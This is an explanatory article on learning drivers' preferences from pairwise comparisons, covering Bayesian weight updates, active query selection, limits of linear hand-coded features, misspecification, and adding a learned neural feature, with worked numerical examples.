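# Expressive and interpretable reward features for learning human driving preferences

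## How a car learns driving preferences from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a way to learn how a person wants a machine to behave. The person chooses between examples of behaviour, and a program fits a scoring formula to those choices. Roboticists have tried the method on many kinds of real and simulated robots, and automated driving is a standard test case.

A typical question shows a person two ways an automated car could drive along a short stretch of road with another vehicle on it. In drive A, the car holds its speed and passes close to the other vehicle, which is changing lanes. In drive B, it slows down and leaves plenty of room. The person says which drive they would prefer. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a post from Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, includes a sample question of this kind, in which a pink car follows a given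 path and the viewer picks one of two paths for an orange car.

A comparison query asks a person which drive they prefer. Each drive is a trajectory, the path and speeds of a car over a few seconds. To score a trajectory, a program needs it described by numbers called features, such as mean speed or the smallest gap to another car. A reward function combines the features into a single score, which is higher for more preferred trajectories. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An engineer writes the feature formulas in advance, and the system learns the weights from the person's answers. The planner, the part of the driving system that chooses a trajectory, then looks for one with a high reward.

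### Why ask, when the car could copy

A car can learn driving preferences by asking people to choose between drives. A seemingly more direct method, inverse reinforcement learning, records someone driving and infers a reward function that explains the recording. Basu points out in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that training on expert demonstrations assumes the demonstrations represent optimal driving. Learning a personal driving style this way also assumes that people want a car to drive them the way they drive themselves.

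Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car performed six of those tasks, combined into four tests. The car drove each test in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the passenger's own. Participants did not know that their own driving was included. Some people in the pilot had recognised their own driving from the effects of the simulator's over-sensitive steering and under-sensitive brakes, so the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and shuffled the order.

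The researchers measured driving style using the distance and time gap to the car ahead, how early the driver braked for an intersection, and the speed through a turn. Each drive's defensiveness score was the average of these features' normalised values. The styles that participants rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one test. On each test, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, yet 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they took for their own correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

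The sample was small, at fifteen students, and the significance test treats about sixty pairs of scores from them as independent. The shift towards defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tests. In another, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The simulator also gave no sensation of motion, and participants chose among only four styles, so their favourite may not be the style they really want. The mismatch between actual and preferred driving is still a serious problem for methods that copy people's driving, because a reward function fitted to these participants' driving would have reproduced a style that many of them did not choose as passengers.

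Comparisons let a person judge a drive without having to demonstrate it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that people find some driving hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, and also have trouble saying how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves. Picking the better of two drives is easier. Stanford ILIAD cites psychological research that found people fairly reliable at such choices when there are few options. However, someone who prefers a drive when watching it from above on a screen might find it frightening as a passenger.

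### From answers to weights

Write Φ(τ) for the list of features of a trajectory τ, and w for the list of weights. The linear reward is

R(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + …

If people never made mistakes, a preference for A over B would mean simply that R(A) is larger than R(B). But people misjudge, and sometimes they hardly care. The usual model therefore makes the choice a matter of probability:

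P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the logistic function. It gives a probability of 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.73 when drive A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so an answer carries no information about any feature on which the two drives score the same.

The program does not commit itself to one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

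p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose some.

In a made-up example, each drive is scored from 0 to 1 on two features: pace, meaning how well the car keeps to its target speed, and clearance, meaning how much room it leaves. Drive A, the close pass, scores 0.8 on pace and 0.3 on clearance. Drive B scores 0.4 on pace and 0.9 on clearance. The program considers only two candidate weight vectors, a hurried one with weights of 3 on pace and 1 on clearance, and a cautious one with weights of 1 on pace and 3 on clearance. Before asking any questions, the program gives each vector a probability of one half. The person then chooses drive B over drive A.

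| Candidate weights (pace, clearance) | R(A) | R(B) | P(chooses B) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (3, 1) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Cautious (1, 3) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

To get the last column, we multiply each prior by the probability of the answer, which gives 0.18 for the hurried candidate and 0.40 for the cautious one. We then divide each product by their total, 0.58, so that they sum to one. If the person chose B again on the same question, the cautious candidate would rise to 0.84. If they chose A instead, it would fall to 0.41, so later answers can correct the effect of a careless one.

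Real weights vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, draw 1,000 sample vectors from the distribution with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more of its time where the probability is high. They also restrict the weights to a length of at most 1, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all trajectories unchanged. (In the logistic model it does change how decisive the predicted answers are. The made-up weights above are longer than 1 to keep the numbers visible.)

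To check whether the procedure works, researchers simulate a person with known weights and measure the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors, which approaches 1 as their directions converge. A real person's true weights are unknown, so the usual test is whether the learned reward predicts answers that the program has not yet seen.

### Choosing the next question

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and people tire of answering. Most systems therefore use active querying, which selects each question by how much information its answer is expected to provide.

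Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume. In the worked example, the products added up to 0.58 before the division, so the answer B removed 0.42 of the total probability. The answer A would have removed 0.58. Since the answer is unknown beforehand, the program scores each question by the smaller of the two amounts, here 0.42, and asks the question with the highest score. The method is greedy, meaning it never plans more than one question ahead, but Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse this can make the result. As Bıyık and Sadigh state it, the greedy method removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95 per cent of that volume takes about three times as many questions.

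A question can remove volume without teaching the car anything. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question showing the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible volume-removal score. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate. This removes half the volume, but the division restores it and leaves the distribution unchanged. The paper argues that volume removal works in practice because the search is imperfect and tends to get stuck on other questions before it finds the useless one. Even then, the questions can be hard to answer. The paper gives the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

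Their replacement is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as a difference of two entropies, where entropy measures uncertainty and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H(answer) is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the person's answer. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, which reflects how torn the person would be. A good question is one the person can answer easily but the program can't yet predict the answer to.

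The example of the two hypothetical passengers, again with a probability of one half each, shows how much the rules differ. The sharpest contrast in the table is between a drive with perfect pace and no clearance and one with perfect clearance and no pace.

| Pair of drives | Difference in pace | Difference in clearance | Volume score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same drive twice | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
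| Drives A and B above | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.42 | 0.15 bits |
| Sharpest contrast | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

Volume removal ranks the empty question as high as the best one, and higher than a question whose answer would have been informative. Information gain ranks the three correctly and takes about as much computation. Bıyık and colleagues report that it led to faster learning in simulation, and that people who answered questions about a physical Fetch robot found the ones it chose easier. They also derive a rule for ending the questions once the expected value of another answer no longer exceeds the burden of asking.

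Queries chosen for information gain can be silly. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows one in which the car either hits another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and reverses. The answer might give some information about collisions and lanes, but little about how people like to travel. Katz and colleagues instead draw two weight vectors that are far apart but both plausible given the answers so far, and show the best trajectory for each, so the person answering is in effect comparing two reward functions. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a similar precaution, a prepared pool of 7,000 queries built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations, with rewards that favoured crashing excluded.

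Computing a new query after every answer keeps the person waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh prepare ten at once. This requires more questions overall, because they choose each query without knowing the answers to the others in its batch. A batch can also contain near-duplicates. One of their methods for avoiding this finds the two most similar candidates, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for these methods, covers further variants, including questions that ask for the best of several trajectories.

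### The driving simulator and its four features

Much of this work uses the same small driving simulator. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, the road has three lanes and two cars. A red car, representing a human driver, always follows the same path from the rightmost lane to the middle one. The person chooses how a blue car should drive around it. Eight numbers describe the scene at any moment: each car's position across the road, position along it, heading and speed.

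Four hand-coded features turn those numbers into something a reward function can weigh:

- Lane keeping is highest at the centre of a lane and falls as the blue car drifts away from the nearest centre.
- Speed is highest at a target speed and falls with the square of the deviation, whether the car is too fast or too slow.
- Heading is highest when the car points straight along the road.
- Distance to the other car is close to zero when the two are far apart and drops towards −1 as they come together.

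Katz and colleagues define all four features so that higher values are better, and allow only weights of zero or above. This shrinks the space the program has to search, but it also means the program cannot represent a passenger who likes to be close to other cars. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* uses seven features, including the distance to the edge of the road, a preference for the right lane and a penalty for reversing.

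Sadigh and colleagues tested volume removal in a simulated driving domain. Their program constructed its queries rather than picking them from a list. It searched a continuous range of possible movements for two trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics while other agents moved around it. The method reached the desired reward faster than alternatives that did not choose their queries actively or did not construct them. According to Katz and colleagues, the human participants in a follow-up study ended up with similar reward functions.

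The learned weights may be similar because people wanted much the same drive, or because they wanted different drives and the features could not capture the difference. Katz and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suspect that the four features are too few to tell driving styles apart. Similar weights alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce them.

### Expressiveness and interpretability

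The suspicion concerns expressiveness, the range of preferences that some setting of a reward model can represent. More answers help identify the best setting within that range but cannot widen it. For instance, no permitted weight on the speed feature can describe a passenger who would like to travel a fifth below the target speed on an empty road. The weight changes how much a deviation from the target speed matters, but not the speed at which the reward peaks, which the engineer fixed.

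Expressiveness trades off against interpretability, which is how well a person can say what a feature measures and predict how it changes the score. Interpretability covers several abilities that don't always go together, the most basic of which is naming the feature. A passenger can understand and argue with a feature called "distance from the nearest lane centre". Katz and colleagues add an extra feature that has no such name, the output of a neural network fitted to someone's choices.

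The weights on two features can be compared only if the features share a scale. If they do, a weight of 3 on clearance and 1 on pace describes a person who cares three times as much about clearance as about pace. If clearance were measured from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the same preference would have a clearance weight of 0.3. Katz and colleagues normalise their hand-coded features to a magnitude of at most 1 for a similar reason, so that the extra feature stays comparable with them.

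A person may know every feature's name and weight and still be unable to predict the score. For example, in the formula that Katz and colleagues give for distance to the other car, a car exactly alongside another in the next lane scores about −0.82, close to the −1 for two cars in the same spot. A car in the same lane but six lane widths behind scores about −0.04. Few passengers would guess that driving alongside another car scores nearly as badly as a collision. They couldn't learn this from the feature's name or weight, because it depends on the shape of the curve.

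A more expressive model also needs more data. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that methods that learn from demonstrations either require a rigid form, such as a linear reward over predefined features, or need enormous amounts of data. Comparisons make the shortage worse because each answer supplies at most one bit of information.

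## What a fixed set of features can and cannot represent

Katz and colleagues could only suspect that their four features were too few to tell driving styles apart. But when the reward is linear, an engineer can determine exactly whether any set of weights reproduces a person's answers.

### A test for linear rewards

For each answer, subtracting the features of the rejected drive from those of the preferred drive gives a difference vector d, with one number per feature. A linear reward with weights w scores the preferred drive higher exactly when w·d is positive, so weights that fit every choice must make w·d positive for every difference vector. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) call a reward function of any form "human-aligned" if it likewise scores the preferred option higher in every choice. They note that theoretical work on preference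 learning commonly assumes the model contains at least one such function.

By Gordan's theorem, a linear reward has weights that fit every choice if and only if zero lies outside the convex hull of the difference vectors. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors.

If some weighted average of the difference vectors d is zero, no w fits every answer. Such a w would make every w·d positive, so the same weighted average of these numbers would also be positive, but it equals w·0, which is zero. Conversely, if zero lies outside the hull of the difference vectors, the point of the hull nearest to zero can serve as w.

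Here are three made-up answers, with features for pace and clearance:

| Answer | Difference in pace | Difference in clearance | w·d for weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives up pace for clearance | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2. Gives up a little clearance for pace | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3. Chooses the drive that is worse on both | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

```
        clearance
            |
    1       |
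            |
            |
------------0--------------- pace
            |           2
        3   |
```

The line from 1 to 2 passes above and to the right of zero, so some weights, such as equal weights, fit both answers. The triangle formed by all three points encloses zero, so no weights fit all three answers, even if the engineer allows negative ones. Perhaps the person chose the third drive because it was smoother, which neither feature measures.

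No linear reward fits all three of these answers, although any two of them fit some linear reward. In general, when a set of answers conflicts under a model with n features, some n + 1 or fewer of them are enough to show the conflict. With four features, that means at most five answers, few enough for an engineer to read and look for what they have in common.

People sometimes answer carelessly, and a single careless answer can put zero inside the hull. The test therefore shows whether an exact fit exists, but not why one is missing. Repeating the conflicting questions helps to find the cause, because people tend to correct careless answers and stand by real preferences.

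### When the formula has the wrong shape

Suppose a person prefers driving at 25 m/s to driving at either 20 or 30 m/s. If speed is the only feature, a positive weight wrongly ranks 30 m/s above 25, and a negative weight wrongly ranks 20 m/s above 25.

The noisy choice model gives no warning of this. Under that model, the probability of the two answers together is

1 / (1 + exp(−5w)) × 1 / (1 + exp(5w))

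which peaks at w = 0, where it equals one quarter. The program ends up with a reward for someone who does not care about speed, although this person cares about it a good deal. More answers of the same kind make matters worse. After one answer of each kind, a weight of zero is 1.3 times as likely as a weight of 0.2, if the two started out equal. After ten of each, it is 11 times as likely.

Adding speed squared as a second feature fixes the model. With weights of 50 on v and −1 on v², the reward 50v − v² is 600 at 20 m/s, 625 at 25 and 600 at 30. The difference vectors are now (5, 225) and (−5, −275), and the line between them does not pass through zero. The reward is still a weighted sum, so the program can learn the new weight the same way as the old one.

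The extra feature also lets the person's answers set the preferred speed, which the engineer had fixed in advance in the simulator that Katz and colleagues used. With a weight of a on v and −b on v², the reward peaks at v = a/(2b). This makes the weights somewhat harder to interpret, since a weight of 50 on speed no longer means that the person likes to go fast. A reader has to combine the two weights, or the system has to calculate the preferred speed and display it.

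*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a fixed feature list as the start of an infinite list that could represent any cost function, where a cost is a negative reward. Each added feature makes the model more expressive. An engineer who does not want to guess which features to include can use a Gaussian process or a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

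### When no feature records what matters

A more flexible reward function cannot make up for a missing feature. Suppose a person compares a fast drive that leaves a short gap to the car ahead with a slow drive that leaves a long gap. They choose the fast drive on a dry road and the slow one on a wet road. If the only features are speed and gap, both comparisons have the same feature values. A reward function gives one score to each set of feature values, so no reward function, however many weights it has, can score the fast drive higher on the dry road and lower on the wet one.

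The reward the program learns depends on how many of the questions show a wet road. If three in ten do, the best-fitting reward predicts that the person picks the fast drive 70 per cent of the time, whether the road is wet or dry. A planner choosing between the two drives will then always drive fast with a short gap. This will be wrong on every wet road, where a short gap is most dangerous.

Road wetness is a missing feature, meaning that the person cares about it but no feature in the model measures it. The engineer has to record it, but adding it to a linear reward as a third feature does not affect the comparison between two drives. Both drives in a question take place on the same road, so wetness has the same value for both and cancels out in the subtraction. The engineer also has to combine wetness with another feature, for example by adding a "wet gap" that equals the gap on a wet road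 and zero on a dry one.

Say the fast drive goes at 30 m/s with a one-second gap and the slow drive at 20 m/s with a three-second gap. Weights of 1 on speed, 4 on gap and 2 on wet gap then give the right order on both roads:

| Road | Fast drive | Slow drive |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 30 + 4 = 34 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| Wet | 30 + 4 + 2 = 36 | 20 + 12 + 6 = 38 |

The conflicting answers show which fix to try. If two questions have identical feature values and the person reliably answers them differently, the model lacks information. If the values differ, as they did in the speed example, a better formula may be enough.

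### Order of events and strict priorities

Many features are totals or averages over a drive, which discard the order of events. For example, a driver who signals for three seconds before changing lanes has the same total signalling time as one who signals for three seconds afterwards, but a passenger would notice the difference. If the reward scores whole trajectories, an engineer can capture this difference by adding a feature for how long before the lane change the signal came on.

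Order is harder to handle when a reward scores a drive moment by moment. This is usual in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such rewards are typically Markovian, meaning that the score at each moment depends only on the current state and action. The program adds up these scores, usually counting later ones for less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider several separate rewards, which in driving might be for progress, comfort and clearance, and a rule that ranks policies (complete strategies for choosing actions) by their expected totals. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

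That excludes several rules a passenger might well hold. Skalse and Abate go through four, given here with driving examples:

| Rule | Driving example |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | More clearance always wins, and comfort only breaks ties |
| Best worst case | Comfort or progress counts, whichever is worse |
| Number of targets met | The best policy meets the most targets for comfort, progress and clearance |
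| Constraint first | Reach an acceptable clearance, then maximise comfort |

Each rule is an exception to the result only in degenerate cases, such as when comfort is always the worse of the two, so progress never counts. Under the worst-case rule, if each action earns either one unit of comfort or one unit of progress, the best next action depends on which total is lower, and therefore on past actions. A Markovian reward cannot depend on the past unless the engineer adds running totals to the state.

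Skalse and Abate find similar limits on representing attitudes to risk and preferences about which options stay open. For example, someone may prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A passenger who wants the car always to have an escape route cares about what the car could have done, even on a trip where it never needed to swerve.

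These results concern the ranking of all policies. Some Markovian reward can always make a single chosen policy the best, provided that policy is deterministic and does not change over time. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because programs seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, and this reasoning applies to driving. But their theorem does not directly cover a reward that scores whole trajectories, since such a reward can include the smallest gap during the drive, which is not a sum over moments.

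A real-valued score cannot always represent strict priority between features, even when it scores whole trajectories. Suppose a person always prefers more clearance, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when clearance is exactly equal. If both can take any value from 0 to 1, no real-valued score of any form reproduces this order. Each level of clearance would need its own interval of scores, from its least comfortable drive to its most comfortable, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. Since all fractions can be put in a numbered list, all levels of clearance could be too, which is impossible for the numbers from 0 to 1.

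In practice the obstacle is much smaller. If the car measures clearance in steps of 0.1 and comfort runs from 0 to 1, a clearance weight more than ten times the comfort weight enforces the priority. With steps of 0.001, the ratio must exceed a thousand. Few passengers would want such a strict priority anyway, since it means giving up all comfort for slightly more room. They more plausibly want an acceptable gap first, and then comfort. A feature that records whether the gap stayed above a limit can express this preference if its weight is large enough.

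### Moods and changing preferences

A single reward function also assumes a person has one stable set of preferences. Suppose someone has the hurried weights from the earlier worked example on workdays and the cautious weights on family trips. The program asks them to choose between the close pass and the roomier drive, and between perfect pace and perfect clearance. If half the answers come from each set of weights, the best-fitting linear reward has weights of about 1.6 on both features. That reward describes someone who cares equally about pace and clearance, which this person never does.

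*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers rewards with several modes and rewards that change over time. For several modes, the thesis uses ranking queries, in which a person puts a set of drives in order of preference. An even split on a two-way question might come from one mode with no preference or from two modes with opposite preferences. A person usually gives a whole ranking in a single mode, so the choices within it reflect the same reward. The thesis tests the ranking method on a simulated lunar lander and a Fetch robot rather than a car.

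To handle changing preferences, Bıyık combines hierarchical comparison queries with a model of how the reward shifts over time. The ordinary Bayesian update has no such model, so it gives a year-old answer the same influence as one from today. If a passenger chooses the roomier drive ten times and then becomes hurried, they have to choose the close pass seven times before the program again rates the hurried weights as more likely. Sometimes the car can measure something that goes with the mood, such as the time of day or the number of people on board. The mood is then another missing feature, and the engineer can combine that measurement with pace or clearance, just as the wet road is combined with the gap.

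### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

When the true preference lies outside the model, a Bayesian program still produces confident estimates. Bayes' rule only compares candidate weights with each other, because normalizing the probabilities removes any sign that all the candidates predicted badly. As answers accumulate, probability concentrates on the weights that predict them least badly, and the uncertainty shrinks much as it would if those weights were correct. A system that stops asking questions when the expected gain from another answer is small may therefore stop with the wrong reward.

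*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a robot arm that moves near a person. She pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to it.

In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues estimate how well any hypothesis explains what the person did. They add a number β, which they call situational confidence. For a comparison query, the choice model would become

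P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, whatever the weights. As β grows, the choices follow the reward more closely. Doubling the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the program fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and estimates its direction together with β. A direction that explains the person's behaviour gets a high β. If β is low for every direction, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot can then stop and ask or disregard the input.

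Bobu and colleagues tried this with demonstrations on a seven-joint JACO robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot's model had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The program considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers told people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with high confidence. Combining all 12 still gave the right weights, but because two people had come too close to the laptop, β peaked at around 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that no feature measured, β was low for every weight vector and no vector stood out.

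With a different starting position, some people's routes around their own bodies also went around the laptop, and the program wrongly inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. The same can happen whenever a feature in the model varies together with a missing one. For example, a passenger who is nervous around lorries might choose long gaps in every question that shows a lorry. If most questions show lorries, the program will learn that the passenger likes long gaps in general.

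A feature with a clear name also caused difficulty, because the participants and the engineer had different movements in mind for it. The formula for closeness to the table adds up the distance over the whole movement, so the best possible movement drops straight to the table and continues just above it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually. A single gradual demonstration left the right weights uncertain, and the program needed all 12 demonstrations to find them.

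For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues compared the effort of a push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably had another purpose. Data from 12 other people supported this idea: β was significantly higher when they were correcting something that the robot's model included (p = 0.0017).

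In a user study, 12 participants taught the robot as it moved, once with β estimated and once with β fixed. They corrected either the height of a cup above the table or its tilt, and the robot's model did not always include the feature being corrected. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the features of the robot's movement significantly closer to the desired ones (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. If the model lacks tilt, disregarding a push meant to correct it keeps the robot from learning a false preference about height above the table, but does not teach it the preferred tilt.

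Bobu and colleagues point out that the method works less well as models become more expressive, because some hypothesis will then explain almost any single input by accident. Short lists of named features have an advantage here, since it takes fewer answers to discover that they are inadequate. A low β can also come from a wrong model of how people choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulate a program that is mistaken about which options the person considered. In the worst case, the program infers the opposite of what it should. A comparison query mostly avoids this problem by showing the person both options.

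All of these experiments used a robot arm and a handful of features, and Bobu and colleagues leave autonomous vehicles to future work. Comparisons of drives would pose a further problem. In the speed example, the estimate of β cannot distinguish a passenger who is indifferent to speed from one who strongly prefers 25 m/s, because the best β is zero for both. Asking the same question several times can distinguish them, because only the indifferent passenger's answers will vary.

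### Racing styles from a linear reward

A few good features can be enough for some purposes. Muslimani and colleagues, working at Sony AI, trained programs to drive in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, using rewards that were linear in hand-coded features. For a fast driving style, they learned only the weight on progress along the track. For an aggressive style and a timid one, they learned only the weights on overtaking and collisions. They kept all the other weights at values that engineers had set.

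For the fast style, the researchers recorded 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers, sampled them in groups of five and ranked each group automatically by lap time, which gave 1,429 distinct pairs. For the aggressive and timid styles, they used 79 races driven by a program trained to vary its style. Experts watched videos of the races, without any accompanying data, and ranked small groups of races in the same car from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs.

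To fit the weights, Muslimani and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward agrees with a set of preferences. Without ties, it is the number of pairs the reward ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. A score of 1 means the reward ranks every pair correctly, as required by the test for linear rewards. In the speed example, the best possible score is 0. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every ranking unchanged, so a program cannot improve TAC in small steps. The researchers replace the count of correct and incorrect pairs with a smooth curve and call the result Soft-TAC. They compared Soft-TAC with the standard method, which fits the logistic choice model, and with the game's default reward.

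| Style | Feature | Default weight | Logistic model | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The weights are easy to read, and the programs trained on them drove as the weights would suggest. Across 552 cars on one circuit, the fast Soft-TAC driver's best lap averaged 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for the driver trained on the default reward and 277.7 for the one trained with the logistic model. The aggressive Soft-TAC driver made significantly more overtaking attempts than the timid one. It also collided more, left the track more often and finished in a better position.

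The logistic model's weight on progress is low for the same kind of reason that the weight in the speed example is zero. Some of the 1,429 pairs did not fit the single progress feature, and pairs that the logistic model badly mispredicts have a strong influence on the weight. At a weight of 0.5, their influence balanced that of the pairs that did fit. With Soft-TAC, the influence of a badly mispredicted pair fades toward zero, so the other pairs could raise the weight to 7.0.

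The experiment is good evidence that one or two well-chosen weights can produce clearly different ways of driving, but weaker evidence that such features capture what passengers want. Progress along the track is almost the same as lap time, and the researchers picked overtaking and collisions because those features go with the behaviour they had defined as aggressive. Even with sufficient features, good weights can be hard to find. In another part of the paper, RL practitioners tuned eight weights by hand for a simulated lunar lander, on the stated assumption that the features were adequate. Four of the five who worked without TAC scores ended up with rewards under which the lander never landed on the pad.

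Soft-TAC's tolerance for answers that don't fit the rest is useful when those answers are errors, but Muslimani and colleagues note that they may also come from context the features do not capture. Suppose a passenger prefers the fast drive in seven dry-road questions but not in three wet-road ones, and the features do not include road condition. The logistic model learns a modest preference for the fast drive. Soft-TAC would keep raising the fast drive's score until it reached a limit on the weights or training ended, treating the three wet-road answers as mistakes.

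## Adding learned features and nonlinear rewards

When no weights on the named features fit a person's answers, an engineer can study the conflicting answers and write a formula for a new feature. Katz and colleagues instead keep the driving simulator's four hand-coded features and add a fifth, a neural network fitted to one driver's choices.

### Four named features and a learned one

At each moment of a drive, the reward is

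r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

Features φ₁ to φ₄ are hand-coded, and φ₅ is the output of the network. The program sums r over the drive to get the score. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, and φ₅ contains everything nonlinear that the program learns.

The network has four inputs: the blue car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, and its straight-line distance to the red car. These feed 100 hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output unit combines the 100 results and uses a hyperbolic tangent to map the total to between −1 and 1, to match the range of the hand-coded features.

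Two hidden units are enough for the passenger who would like to travel a fifth below the target speed. With the target speed set to 1, a network could compute

φ₅ = tanh(1 − 5·max(0, v − 0.8) − 5·max(0, 0.8 − v))

This is 0.76 at a speed of 0.8 and zero at speeds of 0.6 and 1. Adding it to the hand-coded speed feature, with a weight of 1 on each, moves the peak of the reward from a speed of 1 to 0.8. Hidden units can also combine inputs. A unit that computes max(0, v − d), where v is the speed and d is the distance to the other car, is positive only when v is greater than d, so it can penalise driving fast close to another car without penalising speed or closeness alone.

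The network uses the same measurements as the hand-coded features, so it adds no new information about the scene. But it can transform and combine those measurements in new ways, which can correct a hand-coded formula that has the wrong form.

To train the network, the program computes P, the probability that the person picks drive A, from the logistic choice model. It then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which in its standard form is

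loss = −(1/N) Σ [z log P + (1 − z) log(1 − P)]

Here z is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B, and the sum runs over the N answers. (The version printed in the paper has a misplaced minus sign.) An answer that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that it assigned 0.1 adds 2.3, so the loss mostly comes from answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

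The weights on the four hand-coded features start from the values the program already estimated by asking questions, while the network starts from random numbers. The program updates the network on every pass through the data but the weights only on every twentieth, because Katz and colleagues found that this improved learning. They repeated the training 40 times for each person and kept the five networks that best predicted held-back answers. They also tried more than one learned feature, but the extra ones were redundant and helped little.

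### Fifteen drivers

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that the program chose based on their earlier answers, and then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. The networks were trained on the first 70 of the 100 answers, and the other 30 were used to pick the best five networks.

The learned feature improved accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers. The gains ranged from 2 to 21 per cent, apparently in percentage points, which would be from one or two questions to about sixteen out of 75. A gain of one or two questions is weak evidence for a single driver, but if the feature made no difference, 14 or more of the 15 drivers would improve in only about one in 2,000 studies. The test answers played no part in picking the best five of 40 networks, so that choice doesn't inflate these figures. Some of the gain may come from refitting the hand-coded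 weights, which the program also adjusted.

The drivers who gained least were mostly those whose choices the four hand-coded features already predicted well. The hand-coded features alone were most accurate for user 3, the only driver who gained nothing.

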